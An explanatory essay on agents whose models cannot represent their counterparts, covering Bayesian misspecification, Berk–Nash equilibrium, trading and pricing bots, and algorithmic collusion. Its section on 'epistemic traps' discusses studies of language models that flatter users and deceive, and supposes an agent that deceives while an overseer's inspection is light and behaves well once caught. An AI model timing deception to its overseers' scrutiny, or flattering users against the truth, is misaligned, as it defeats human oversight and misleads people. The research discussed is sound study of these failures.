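# How trading and game-playing agents behave when counterparts fall outside their model class

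## What it means for a counterpart to fall outside an agent's model

Many computer programs now act for people in settings where the outcome depends on what others do. Trading programs buy from and sell to other traders, pricing programs set a shop's prices while rivals set theirs, poker programs bet against an opponent, and assistants built on language models haggle with sellers or other assistants. A counterpart is any party whose actions affect the program's result, whether an enemy, partner, customer or another machine. To choose its own actions, the program, called an agent, needs some prediction of what its counterparts will do. Albrecht and Stone's survey of the methods, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), describes a model as a function whose input is part of the interaction history and whose output is a prediction, such as the other party's next move or goal.

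An agent's model class is the set of counterpart behaviours it can represent, whether a designer specified them or they follow from the agent's design and training. An agent is misspecified when the counterpart's true behaviour is not in that set. The term comes from statistics and economics, and it also applies to people. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) mentions workers who believe a progressive tax schedule is linear. They work too much because they weigh the effort of an extra hour against pay taxed at their average rate, when that pay is taxed at the higher marginal rate. Such workers may have years of payslips, but the schedules they consider don't include a progressive one.

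### Where the model class sits

The simplest model of a counterpart is a list of opponent "types". The designer supplies a handful, each a complete rule that turns the history of play into probabilities for the next action, and the agent assigns each type a probability. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) tested this in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* on 78 small repeated games, using lists of ten types that always included the true one. The agent often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and in most cases within twenty. That speed is the appeal of a list, but it depends on the list including the true type or one close to it.

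Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, so poker programs have usually solved a smaller version of the game, called an "abstraction", and carried its solution over to the real one (Brown and Sandholm, 2017, *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*). The smaller version might allow only a few bet sizes, while real opponents may bet any amount. For years the standard remedy was to round. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) gives the example of treating a bet of $150 as one of $200. The restriction on the opponent came from the list of permitted moves rather than from an explicit theory of the opponent's character.

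A neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) may have neither a list nor a simplified game. Its expectations come from the partners it trained with. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how narrow these expectations can be. They trained agents together in several separate runs of the same game, then matched an agent from one run with a partner from another. In a game of laser tag, the mismatched agents earned 34.2 percent less reward than they had with their own training partners, even though the rules were the same and the new partners had learned by the same method.

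Some learners do not represent counterparts. They treat other agents as part of the environment and assume that the environment will keep behaving as it has. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) calls this approach "ignore" and ranks it lowest of five levels, the highest being "theory of mind". The survey's running example is a predator chasing a prey that may switch between several ways of behaving. An "ignore" predator treats a switch as random fluctuation, and it cannot represent the possibility that the prey switched because the predator had learned its habits.

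These forms differ in how easily an outsider can inspect them. Anyone can read a list of types or permitted bets and see what is missing. With a trained network, an outsider must infer the boundary of the model class from behaviour, so claims about it deserve more suspicion.

### Unlikely, unrepresentable, or a bug

A bad result against a seemingly odd counterpart can have different causes. The agent's model class may include the behaviour but assign it a low probability, as when a card player knows that some people bluff with nothing but doubts that this opponent is doing so. The model class may be unable to represent the behaviour at all. Or the program may contain an ordinary bug, as when a shop's software drops a digit, offers a $199 lamp for $19, and sells out to customers who are behaving normally.

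More experience cures only the improbable case. To see why, take Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence. The agent gives each hypothesis a starting probability, the prior. After every observation it multiplies that number by the probability which the hypothesis had assigned to what happened, and then rescales so that the total is one. For any two hypotheses A and B,

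odds of A over B after = odds before × P(observation | A) / P(observation | B).

Suppose an agent plays a guessing game against an opponent who shows heads or tails. The agent considers only two kinds of opponent, one who shows heads with probability 0.7 and one who shows heads with probability 0.2, and initially treats them as equally likely. The real opponent tosses a fair coin, so the true probability of heads is 0.5, which is outside the agent's model.

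Each head multiplies the odds for 0.7 by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A head and a tail together multiply them by 1.3125, so after 50 rounds with 25 heads and 25 tails the odds are 1.3125^25, or about 900 to 1 in favour of 0.7.

The general tool for predicting where such beliefs end up is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a hypothesis p accounts for data that come from a true distribution q:

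D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / p(y) ), summed over the possible outcomes y.

For the coin this gives

D(0.5 ‖ 0.7) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087

D(0.5 ‖ 0.2) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.223

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The member of the model class with the smallest divergence is the best fit, here 0.7. The gap of 0.136 is the average amount by which each round raises the logarithm of the odds, and 50 × 0.136 = 6.8, whose exponential is again about 900. Luck still matters at this length. In roughly one run out of six the coin shows 21 heads or fewer and the agent leans towards 0.2. By 500 rounds that happens about three times in a thousand.

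So the misspecified learner has become certain rather than confused. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) sets out a general theorem, which goes back to the statistician Robert Berk in 1966, that under mild conditions belief in every model except the best-fitting one shrinks exponentially, whether or not that model is true. (When the agent's own actions shape the data, economists call the resting point a Berk–Nash equilibrium.) The exception is when models tie for the best fit. If the agent allows only 0.25 and 0.75 and the truth is 0.5, both fit equally badly, and belief swings forever between near-certainty in one and in the other.

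An agent that is certain of a wrong model can lose money. Suppose the agent wins a dollar for each correct guess of a coin flip and loses a dollar for each wrong one. If it believes the coin lands heads with probability 0.7, it always guesses heads and expects to make 40 cents a round, so it would pay 30 cents a round to play. If the coin is actually fair, its guesses break even on average, and it loses an average of 30 cents a round to the fee.

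The same 50 rounds contain good evidence against 0.7. An opponent that plays heads with probability 0.7 should have shown about 35 heads, and would show 25 or fewer only about once in 400 such runs. But Bayesian updating only compares the listed hypotheses with each other, so it never makes this check. As Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019) point out in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, the result is a relative likelihood, which doesn't establish whether any of the hypotheses is correct. All the probability can end up on a single type that is, in Albrecht and Stone's phrase, "almost arbitrarily incorrect".

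If 0.5 is added to the list at starting odds of 1 to 1,000 against 0.7, each round favours the truth by 0.087 nats on average, so 0.5 typically draws level after about 80 rounds and leads by about 1,000 to 1 after 160. A low prior therefore only delays learning. A prior of zero stays at zero however many rounds are played, because updating multiplies the prior, and Fudenberg and Lanzani observe that a strictly Bayesian agent would for this reason keep its misspecification forever. Game theorists call the requirement that the prior give the truth some weight a grain of truth. The bug in the lamp shop is a different problem because it is outside the agent's beliefs, so updating them does not fix it.

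### When a wrong model does harm

Every model of a person or a firm simplifies, so nearly every agent is misspecified in some respect. The error matters if it changes the agent's action, and often it doesn't. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to match a counterpart's move once, while the counterpart plays left, right, left, right. In the first case, the agent considers two wrong types, one that always plays right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both predict right in the second round, so the agent succeeds by then at the latest. In the second case, the agent considers only one wrong type, which plays right, left, right, left. The agent then picks the opposite of the counterpart's move in every round, yet always expects to match in the next.

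When a counterpart falls outside an agent's model, the damage tends to take one of four forms. One is overreaction, a response out of proportion to what happened, often because other agents respond to the response. For example, shoppers who see a half-empty shelf of toilet paper may infer a shortage and buy extra, which empties the shelf and leads the next shopper to infer the same.

Freezing means halting, withdrawing or dithering because no available action looks acceptable under the model. The term comes from robots in crowds, which stop when their planners classify every path forward as unsafe. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) describes a milder version at a doorway wide enough for a robot and a pedestrian to pass together. The robot's model assumes the pedestrian will walk straight through without giving way, so the robot makes a needless detour, although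 a real person would probably have moved over a little. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), even perfect knowledge of everyone's path does not prevent freezing if the model leaves out cooperation.

A counterpart exploits an agent when it repeatedly gains from the agent's predictable error. For example, if a market trader always drops the price by a third when a customer starts to walk away, many customers will soon start to walk away just to get the discount.

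Miscoordination is a loss to both sides that occurs because each expects conventions the other does not follow. Either convention can work if both sides follow it, as with driving on the left or the right. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how systems of several AI agents fail, reports a test with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early language model from OpenAI. One copy was trained on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies.

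### Playing safe without a model

An agent can do without a model of its counterpart in one setting, the two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain equals the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees a minimum expected result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move with probability one third, and the value is zero.

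Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives the usual definition, which is the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against the opponent best suited to beat it. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each loses an average of 0.25 points per game to an opponent who always plays paper, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.25. The equilibrium player has an exploitability of zero, but also wins nothing, on average, from an opponent who always plays rock. The guarantee covers only the game that the program solved, so if that was a simplified game, a bet outside it can still cause losses.

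Programs often look for equilibrium strategies through self-play, learning by playing copies or earlier versions of themselves. For some algorithms, the average strategy provably converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but the proof doesn't cover games with three or more players. In Ganzfried's runs of a three-player toy poker game, one of the standard algorithms did very well for several hundred iterations and then got markedly worse. Games where the players share an interest pose a different problem. A program may learn one convention through self-play, such as driving on the left, and then meet a partner that learned to drive on the right.

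### Questions for a real case

Real cases are rarely labeled as falling outside an agent's model, so it helps to ask the same questions about each one. Which counterparts could the agent's model represent, and how did the actual counterpart differ from them? What did the agent do, and did it detect a problem? Would a simpler explanation be enough, such as a bug, bad luck, or an agent that plays badly against everyone?

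In the ambulance experiment, the two trained models had learned opposite conventions, and together they blocked the road. Neither had earlier encounters from which it could have noticed the mismatch. General incompetence explains little of the failure, because the untrained copies succeeded in 38 of 40 scenes. The experimenters created the clash on purpose, so the 77.5 percent failure rate is not an estimate of how often such clashes occur on real roads.

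## Learners that assume their opponent does not react

Unlike the ambulance models, an agent that meets the same counterpart repeatedly can learn from it, but this experience may mislead the agent if its model leaves out the counterpart's reactions. In repeated matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails in every round, and the learner wins a dollar if the sides match and loses a dollar if they differ. The learner assumes that the opponent tosses a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. It counts the heads and tails it has seen, starting from 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails to represent its prior, takes the share of heads as the probability of heads, and shows the more likely side. Game theorists call this rule fictitious play. The opponent knows the rule, so it predicts the learner's next choice and shows the other side.

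| Round | Count of heads | Count of tails | Estimated chance of heads | Learner shows | Opponent shows | Learner expects | Learner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | heads | tails | +$0.33 | −$1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.400 | tails | heads | +$0.20 | −$1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.571 | heads | tails | +$0.14 | −$1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.444 | tails | heads | +$0.11 | −$1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.545 | heads | tails | +$0.09 | −$1 |
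| 6 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.462 | tails | heads | +$0.08 | −$1 |

The learner loses every round and is $1,000 behind after 1,000 rounds. Under its model, its expected gain in round t is 1/(2t + 1) dollars, which shrinks towards zero as its estimate approaches one half. Its expected total gain over the 1,000 rounds is about $3.44.

The learner's forecasts of frequency look accurate throughout. Heads comes up in half the rounds, and after 250 rounds the estimate is within a thousandth of 0.5. The regular alternation isn't evidence against the model either, because a coin of fixed bias is equally likely to produce any ordering of the same number of heads and tails. The payoffs reveal the error. By the learner's own forecasts, the chance of losing the first six rounds is about 1 in 190, and the chance of losing the first twenty is about 1 in 5 million. But the learner never makes this check, and no coin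 of any bias could explain why the opponent's side always differs from its own. The learner could have broken even on average by tossing a fair coin out of the opponent's sight, which is the equilibrium strategy in this game.

### Fitting data that the agent's own play produces

In matching pennies, a learner's play affects the data it learns from, unlike guesses about someone else's coin toss. The best-fitting belief therefore depends on how the learner plays, which in turn depends on its belief. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014; published in Econometrica in 2016) defined a resting point for this loop.

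Take one player, and write x for an action and y for what the player observes after it. Given how everyone else plays, the truth is a probability Q(y | x) for each observation after each action. The player's model class is a set of candidate accounts Q_θ(y | x), one for each value of a parameter θ. If the player takes action x in a share σ(x) of the rounds, the misfit of θ is

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) · D( Q(· | x) ‖ Q_θ(· | x) ), summed over the actions x.

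This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, averaged over actions and weighted by how often the player takes each one. An action that the player never takes has a weight of zero, so the data do not constrain beliefs about it. The best fits are the values of θ with the smallest K. The shares σ are a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief with all its weight on best fits makes every action the player uses optimal. In a game with several players, this has to hold for all of them at once.

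Nash equilibrium, like Berk–Nash equilibrium, requires optimal actions, but it also requires correct beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, under mild conditions, every finite game has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium. They also prove that if the play of such learners settles down, it does so at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but they do not prove that it will settle down.

We can check the definition on the matching pennies learner by treating the opponent's countermove as a fact about the environment. When the learner shows heads, the opponent always shows tails. A coin with heads probability θ assigns that probability 1 − θ, so the misfit is −ln(1 − θ). When the learner shows tails, the misfit is −ln θ. If the learner shows each side half the time, the average misfit is smallest at θ = 0.5, and under that belief both sides look equally good. Half heads and half tails is therefore a Berk–Nash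 equilibrium, in which the learner expects to break even but loses a dollar a round. The misfit at this equilibrium is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats a round, which is large given that the learner's move fully determines the opponent's.

In the two-player version of the definition, the players choose independently, which rules out an opponent who foresees each move. Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge in a later survey that players in these models learn as if the others repeat a fixed strategy, which is generally false while everyone is still learning. A player who knew the others' learning rules could try to manipulate them, and play might then settle on something that is not an equilibrium.

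### Buying from people who know more

In a trading example from the same paper, the counterpart is a group of sellers. A buyer posts a price for an item without knowing what it is worth. Each seller knows their own value for the item and sells if the price is at least that high. Items that sellers value more are also worth more to the buyer, but the buyer thinks the two values are unrelated.

Suppose that sellers' values range evenly from $0 to $100 and that each item is worth $30 more to the buyer than to its seller. At a price of a dollars, a share a/100 of sellers accept. Their own values average a/2, so the items they sell are worth a/2 + 30 to the buyer on average. The true expected profit per offer is

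(a/100) × (a/2 + 30 − a),

which peaks at $4.50 when the price is $30. The buyer instead believes that items are worth some average amount m whatever the price. It therefore maximises (a/100) × (m − a), and the answer is to offer half of m.

Suppose the buyer first offers $40, learns the worth only of items it buys, and re-estimates m from its latest purchases. The items it buys at $40 are worth $50 on average, so it cuts its offer to half of that, $25. At $25 it gets only less valuable items, worth $42.50 on average, so it cuts its offer again to $21.25. The offers converge to $20, because the items it buys at that price are worth $40 on average and half of that is $20.

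At this point the buyer expects a profit of $4.00 per offer and gets $4.00, so unlike the matching pennies learner, it has no losing streak to notice. It doesn't offer $30 because it believes it would pay more for the same goods and earn only $3.00, but the higher price would attract better goods and earn $4.50.

More information would reveal this problem but not fix it. Esponda and Pouzo's 2016 *Supplement to "Berk–Nash Equilibrium"* also covers the case where the buyer learns the worth of every item, including those it fails to buy. With the numbers above, m becomes $80 and the buyer offers $40. It expects to earn $16 per offer but again earns $4, this time because it pays too much. A buyer that compared its expected and actual earnings would discover the error here, but not in the earlier case.

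### When play settles and when it cycles

Beliefs tend to settle when an action produces data that support taking it again. Esponda and Pouzo's survey states this exactly for agents with finitely many actions and observations. If an action is the only optimal one under every belief that best fits the data it generates, an agent that starts with beliefs close enough to these will, with high probability, eventually settle on that action permanently, and the converse also holds.

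An action may instead produce data that lead the learner to prefer a different action. In an example that goes back to the economist Yaw Nyarko in 1991, a firm can charge $2 or $10. It sells 34 units on average at $2 and 2 units at $10, so the low price brings in $68 and the high price $20. The firm believes that sales follow the line A − B × price, with A between 33 and 40 and B between 3 and 3.5. The true averages lie on the line with A = 42 and B = 4, which the firm has ruled out.

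If the firm always charges $2, the best-fitting line has A = 40 and B = 3. That line predicts 10 sales at $10, for revenue of $100, so the firm raises its price. If it always charges $10, it sells 2 units, and every line that fits this predicts revenue of at least $53 at $2, so it cuts the price again. The firm never settles on one price, but the share of periods in which it charges $10 settles at about one in 36. At that rate, the best fit is A = 40 and B = 10/3, and each price appears to bring in $66.67.

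The firm's actual revenue also averages $66.67, so it could detect its model's error only by checking sales at each price. At $10, for example, it sells 2 units where the model predicts 6.67. The firm loses only about 2 percent of what it would earn by charging $2 every time. A learner can therefore cycle forever without losing much, and the matching pennies learner does so much worse only because its opponent exploits it.

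A tiny error can also pull an agent away from the truth after it has nearly found it. The survey's example, from work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, is a person learning about their own ability, but the same can happen to a shop that runs advertising trials to learn whether its customers respond weakly or strongly. The chance of a sale is a base rate plus the size of the trial times the customers' responsiveness, which is either 0.2 or 0.5. Suppose the true base rate is 0.30 and the true responsiveness is 0.2, but the shop believes the base rate is 0.25. The shop runs smaller trials as it becomes surer of the answer. In a trial of size 0.1, the true chance of a sale is 0.32. The weak-response model predicts 0.27 and the strong-response model predicts 0.30, so the strong-response model fits better even though it is wrong. Whenever the shop is nearly convinced that the response is weak, the results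 of its small trials therefore push it towards the strong-response model. Small trials also favour that model when the shop is nearly certain of it, so the shop can remain wrong. If the error in the base rate is smaller, the same thing happens, but only once the trials are smaller too.

Proving whether play converges is often hard. In *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, Esponda and Pouzo (2025) offer a way to narrow down which actions can persist without such a proof. Their procedure starts with all the actions and removes those that are not optimal under any belief that best fits data from the remaining actions, repeating until no more can be removed. With probability one, every action that the learner keeps returning to is among those left.

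For the trading buyer who sees only what it buys, the procedure starts with every price from $1 to $100. Whatever mix of these prices the buyer has offered, the items it bought are worth about $30 to $80 on average, so only prices from about $15 to $40 remain. Data from those prices narrow the range to roughly $19 to $25, and the next pass narrows it to $19.70 to $21.25. The range closes in on $20, and when only one action remains, the theorem guarantees that play converges to it. For the firm with two prices, data from each price justify the other, so both remain, and the theorem doesn't give how often the firm uses each.

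### Why a wrong model can outlast a better one

Learners could in principle drop their models for better ones, and firms with bad models could go out of business. Fudenberg and Lanzani's 2023 paper on persistent misspecification studies this competition between models. Each generation of agents learns from the data that the previous generation left, and models whose holders earn more become more common. A rival model's success therefore depends on the action it leads to, and a rival that explains the existing data better can still lose.

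The buyers who offer $20 can illustrate both outcomes. Suppose a few newcomers study these buyers' records and use the seller's asking price to estimate an item's worth. Newcomers who allow any straight-line relation find that an item is worth $30 more than its seller asks. They offer $30, earn $4.50 instead of $4.00, and multiply. Other newcomers assume that every extra dollar in the asking price adds $1.90 to the worth. Their best-fitting line misses by about $5.20 on a typical item, so it fits the records better than the old belief that every item is worth $40, which misses by $5.77. Their line also predicts that the average item bought at an offer of $100 is worth $116. They offer $100, receive items worth $80 on average, and lose an average of $20 per purchase. The old model survives these newcomers because nobody has records of expensive items that would correct their line before they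 act on it.

In those examples, no model does better than the right one. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020, revised 2025) shows that this changes when counterparts respond to what a player believes. He and Libgober let agents with different models meet in pairs, and they call a model stable if its holders earn at least as much as any small group holding another model. Under some conditions a correct model fails this test. The model they construct to outperform it resembles an "illusion of control", in which agents think that the outcome depends only on their own choice.

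A market with two firms illustrates their point. The firms have no costs and choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus total output. If both firms understand the market, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose one firm believes that the price depends only on its own output, q. Its rival understands both the market and this firm, and makes the best reply, (12 − q)/2, so the price is 6 − q/2. The mistaken firm treats this as the market's demand curve and maximises q × (6 − q/2), which gives q = 6. Its rival cuts back to 3. The mistaken firm earns 18 and the rival 9.

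The deluded firm does well because its mistaken demand curve already includes the rival's cuts in output as the firm produces more. It therefore behaves like a firm that has committed itself to a high output. Because it learns the curve from data, it also adjusts its output to the size of the market. If the market is twice as large, with a price of 24 minus total output, it produces 12 and earns 72, where two firms with correct models earn 64 each. A firm stuck at an output of 6 would earn only 54 there. If the two market sizes are equally common, the best single fixed output earns an average of 40.5, barely more than the 40 that each of two firms with correct models earns, while the deluded learner averages 45.

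The advantage depends on the rival recognising the deluded firm and cutting its own output. If the rival kept producing 4, the price would be 2 and the deluded firm's profit would be 12. Two deluded firms that both produce 6 drive the price to zero. With these numbers and unchanged beliefs, the delusion is an advantage only while fewer than about 18 percent of firms share it. He and Libgober also show that the opposite pattern is possible. Agents with a wrong model may earn less than those with the rival model while they are rare and more once they are common, because they learn more profitable beliefs from meeting each other.

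Predictability can therefore hurt or help a learner, depending on the game. The matching pennies opponent gains by doing the reverse of what the learner does, while the rival firm's best response is to make room for the learner. Some pricing programs also leave rivals out of their demand estimates, though those rivals may be learning programs rather than well-informed firms.

### Language models in "epistemic traps"

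In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models. They argue that sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination and deception persist because they are rational under a misspecified model of the world, and that rewarding better behaviour may therefore not remove them.

Their model of sycophancy has two actions. Agreeing with the user earns a reward with probability p, and correcting the user earns one with probability r. The agent cannot represent these as separate numbers. It believes that agreeing succeeds with probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ, as if users reward either agreement or honesty. If it agrees in a share s of cases, the best fit is

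θ = s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − r),

and it prefers to agree whenever θ is above one half.

Suppose that agreeing earns a reward 60 percent of the time and correcting 90 percent. An agent that always agrees estimates the success rate of agreeing as θ = 0.6, infers that correcting would succeed only 40 percent of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects arrives at θ = 0.1 and keeps correcting. Both are Berk–Nash equilibria, although correcting is rewarded much more often. If the success rates are instead 20 and 40 percent, each action makes the other look better, and the agent cycles between them. Xu and colleagues prove that always correcting is the only possible long-run outcome when correcting succeeds more than half the time and agreeing less than half. An agent with a correct model would only need correcting to succeed more often than agreeing. If both success rates are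 zero, this agent is equivalent to the matching pennies learner, because it believes that whenever one action fails, the other would have succeeded.

The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on forcing the two probabilities to add up to one. An agent that tracked a separate success rate for each answer, and tried both often enough, would avoid the error. Xu and colleagues present this as a simple example of a larger class of errors and do not show that any language model holds such a belief.

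Xu and colleagues tested the theory by giving six models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, questions in which the user states something false, such as that the earth is flat. The model could agree with the user or correct them, and the prompt told it to maximise a satisfaction score and to look at what had earned rewards. They tried 100 combinations of reward rates for the two answers, with 50 rounds in each run and the ten latest results in view. As the theory predicts, the models were reliably honest when only honesty was rewarded often, varied a great deal from run to run when both answers were, and switched answers most often when neither was.

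Xu and colleagues overstate their results when they write that these "definitively" rule out standard equilibrium models. A program that repeated an answer while it was rewarded, and switched when it was not, would also produce long runs of one answer when both rewards were common and frequent switching when both were rare. Ten noisy results are also too few to tell a 20 percent reward rate from a 40 percent one with any confidence, so even a learner with a correct model would switch back and forth. The experiment shows how these models respond to short reward histories, but not whether they have the belief described in the theorem.

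In the paper's account of deception, honesty yields 10, successful deception yields 100, and getting caught yields −100, so deception is worthwhile if the agent puts the chance of getting caught below 45 percent. If an agent cannot believe in a risk above 10 percent but the true risk is 80 percent, its best-fitting estimate stays at 10 percent however often it gets caught. It expects deception to yield 80 on average, receives an average of −60, and continues deceiving. An agent that cannot believe in a risk below 90 percent stays honest whatever the true risk. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should restrict what an agent can believe, so that unsafe actions never look worthwhile, instead of relying on rewards and penalties.

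That protection is less robust than they suggest, because the 45 percent threshold depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for successful deception were more than 1,000, even an agent certain that the risk was at least 90 percent could find deception worthwhile.

They also consider an agent that can believe in any risk between 10 and 60 percent. Both honesty and deception are rationalizable for this agent, which they describe as brittle alignment. But the rationalizability theorem only establishes that any behavior that persists is rationalizable, not that every rationalizable behavior persists. If the true risk were 80 percent, a Bayesian agent with this range of beliefs that remembered every outcome would deceive a limited number of times, move its estimate towards the 60 percent maximum, and then stay honest. In the experiments, models with a prompt meant to produce this range of beliefs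 often kept deceiving at an intermediate rate. Their ten-round memory may be part of the reason, since ten honest rounds in a row erase every record of getting caught.

Xu and colleagues also used prompts to induce the other beliefs. Models given the overconfident prompt deceived almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to get caught, while models given the pessimistic prompt almost never did, even at no risk. This clearly shows how far instructions can outweigh evidence. But the theorem and the proposed remedy are about models that cannot represent certain beliefs, and a prompt does not remove a model's ability to represent a belief.

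The theory also assumes a single agent in a stationary environment, where the chances of reward and detection stay the same whatever the agent has done before. Real users and overseers react to what the agent does. A user may welcome an assistant's agreement, then discover that it was mistaken and stop trusting the assistant. An overseer might inspect 20 percent of an agent's actions while its record is clean and 90 percent for a while after catching it. With the payoffs above, deception earns 60 on average under the light inspection and loses 80 under the heavy one. An agent that assumes a constant risk would estimate a single average across both. An agent that understood the overseer could deceive while inspection was light and, once caught, behave well until it became light again. Theorems that assume constant risks do not cover such an agent.

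## Pricing programs that ignore their rivals

In April 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book on how fruit flies develop. Used copies started at $35.54. Two shops offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the listing for days and worked out the shops' pricing rules, which he described in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

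Once a day the shop profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. One round of the two rules multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, and ten rounds multiply them by about 10.8. In millions of dollars, the rules take bordeebook's price through

2.2, 2.8, 3.5, 4.5, 5.7, 7.2, 9.2, 11.6, 14.7, 18.7, 23.7.

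The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's soon followed, falling to $134.97.

Each rule makes some sense against a shop whose price stays fixed. Eisen guesses that profnath wanted to undercut other sellers slightly. He thinks bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it had to charge more than profnath did. Against a fixed price, each rule would have changed its shop's price once and stopped. But neither rule could represent a rival whose price depended on its own, so the two prices rose by 27 percent a day. A price cap would have ended the spiral early. Its absence looks like an ordinary bug, but it mattered only because the two rules were responding to each other.

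### Experiments that move together

Programs that learn from their own sales can also leave out the rival, and their mistakes are harder to spot because the prices look plausible. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers that each use a bandit algorithm, which tries different prices and increasingly repeats the ones that pay. Their main choice was a version of UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". In its basic form UCB gives each price the score

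average profit at this price so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the current period and n is the number of times the seller has charged that price. It then charges the price with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for prices that the seller has rarely tried. A monopolist using this rule will find its best price. A seller with a rival has a misspecified model, because the program treats the effect of the rival's price as random noise.

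In the simulations the sellers have no costs, and each one sells

0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price.

Two sellers who knew this would each charge $0.40 and earn 0.144 per period if they competed, or charge $0.80 and earn 0.192 if they colluded.

A seller that raises its price by 10 cents alone loses 0.09 in sales. If its rival raises its price by 10 cents at the same time, the seller loses only 0.03, because customers can't switch to a cheaper option. A program that ignores the rival can't tell these cases apart. In an appendix, Hansen and colleagues work out what happens when each seller fits a straight line to its own prices and sales. If the two sellers' past prices always moved together, each estimates its sales as 0.48 − 0.3 × own price. Each then underestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price alone, and the best price on that line is $0.80. If past prices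 were unrelated, each seller correctly estimates the slope as −0.9, with the effect of the rival's average price included in the constant. Both then end up at $0.40, so ignoring the rival does no harm as long as the sellers' price experiments are independent.

Hansen and colleagues prove that two separate UCB sellers run the same experiments when there are only two prices and demand has no randomness. Suppose the prices are $0.80 and $0.40. Each seller earns 0.192 if both charge the high price and 0.144 if both charge the low one. If they charge different prices, the seller with the low price earns 0.24 and the other earns nothing. The low price therefore earns more whatever the rival charges.

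In the first two periods each seller tries each price once. Suppose they do so in opposite orders. Each then has a record of 0.24 for the low price and 0 for the high one, and since they use the same formula, both charge $0.40 in period 3. In period 4 the bonus for the less-tried price makes both switch to $0.80. From period 3 onwards they always charge the same price as each other, so neither sees again what undercutting alone would earn. The low price now always earns 0.144 and the high price 0.192. These results gradually outweigh the first two, and the share of periods at the low price falls towards zero.

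Random demand can break this lockstep because it gives the sellers different records. In the main simulations the sellers chose among 91 prices for two million periods, and Hansen and colleagues varied the size of the random swings in profit. The table gives the median prices at the end of 500 runs.

| Largest random swing in profit per period | ±10 | ±5 | ±2.5 | ±1 | ±0.4 | ±0.2 | ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
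| Two UCB sellers | $0.47 | $0.45 | $0.48 | $0.64 | $0.70 | $0.74 | $0.75 |
| Two sellers that choose a random price 1 percent of the time | $0.42 | $0.41 | $0.41 | $0.41 | $0.41 | $0.41 | $0.41 |
| One UCB seller and a rival that copies its price | $0.65 | $0.71 | $0.75 | $0.78 | $0.79 | $0.80 | $0.80 |

The other two rows support the explanation. Independent random experiments keep prices close to the competitive level even when demand is almost steady, and forced copying leads to high prices even when demand is very noisy.

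The UCB sellers charging $0.75 are still making a mistake, since the best reply to a rival at that price is about $0.52. But because they all make the same mistake, each earns about a third more than it would under competition, and customers pay higher prices.

Hansen and colleagues also looked at 830 popular products on Amazon. Where demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews, the top two sellers charged more relative to other sellers, as the theory predicts. This evidence is weak because the data don't include the sellers' algorithms or costs, and shared costs alone could make two sellers' prices move together.

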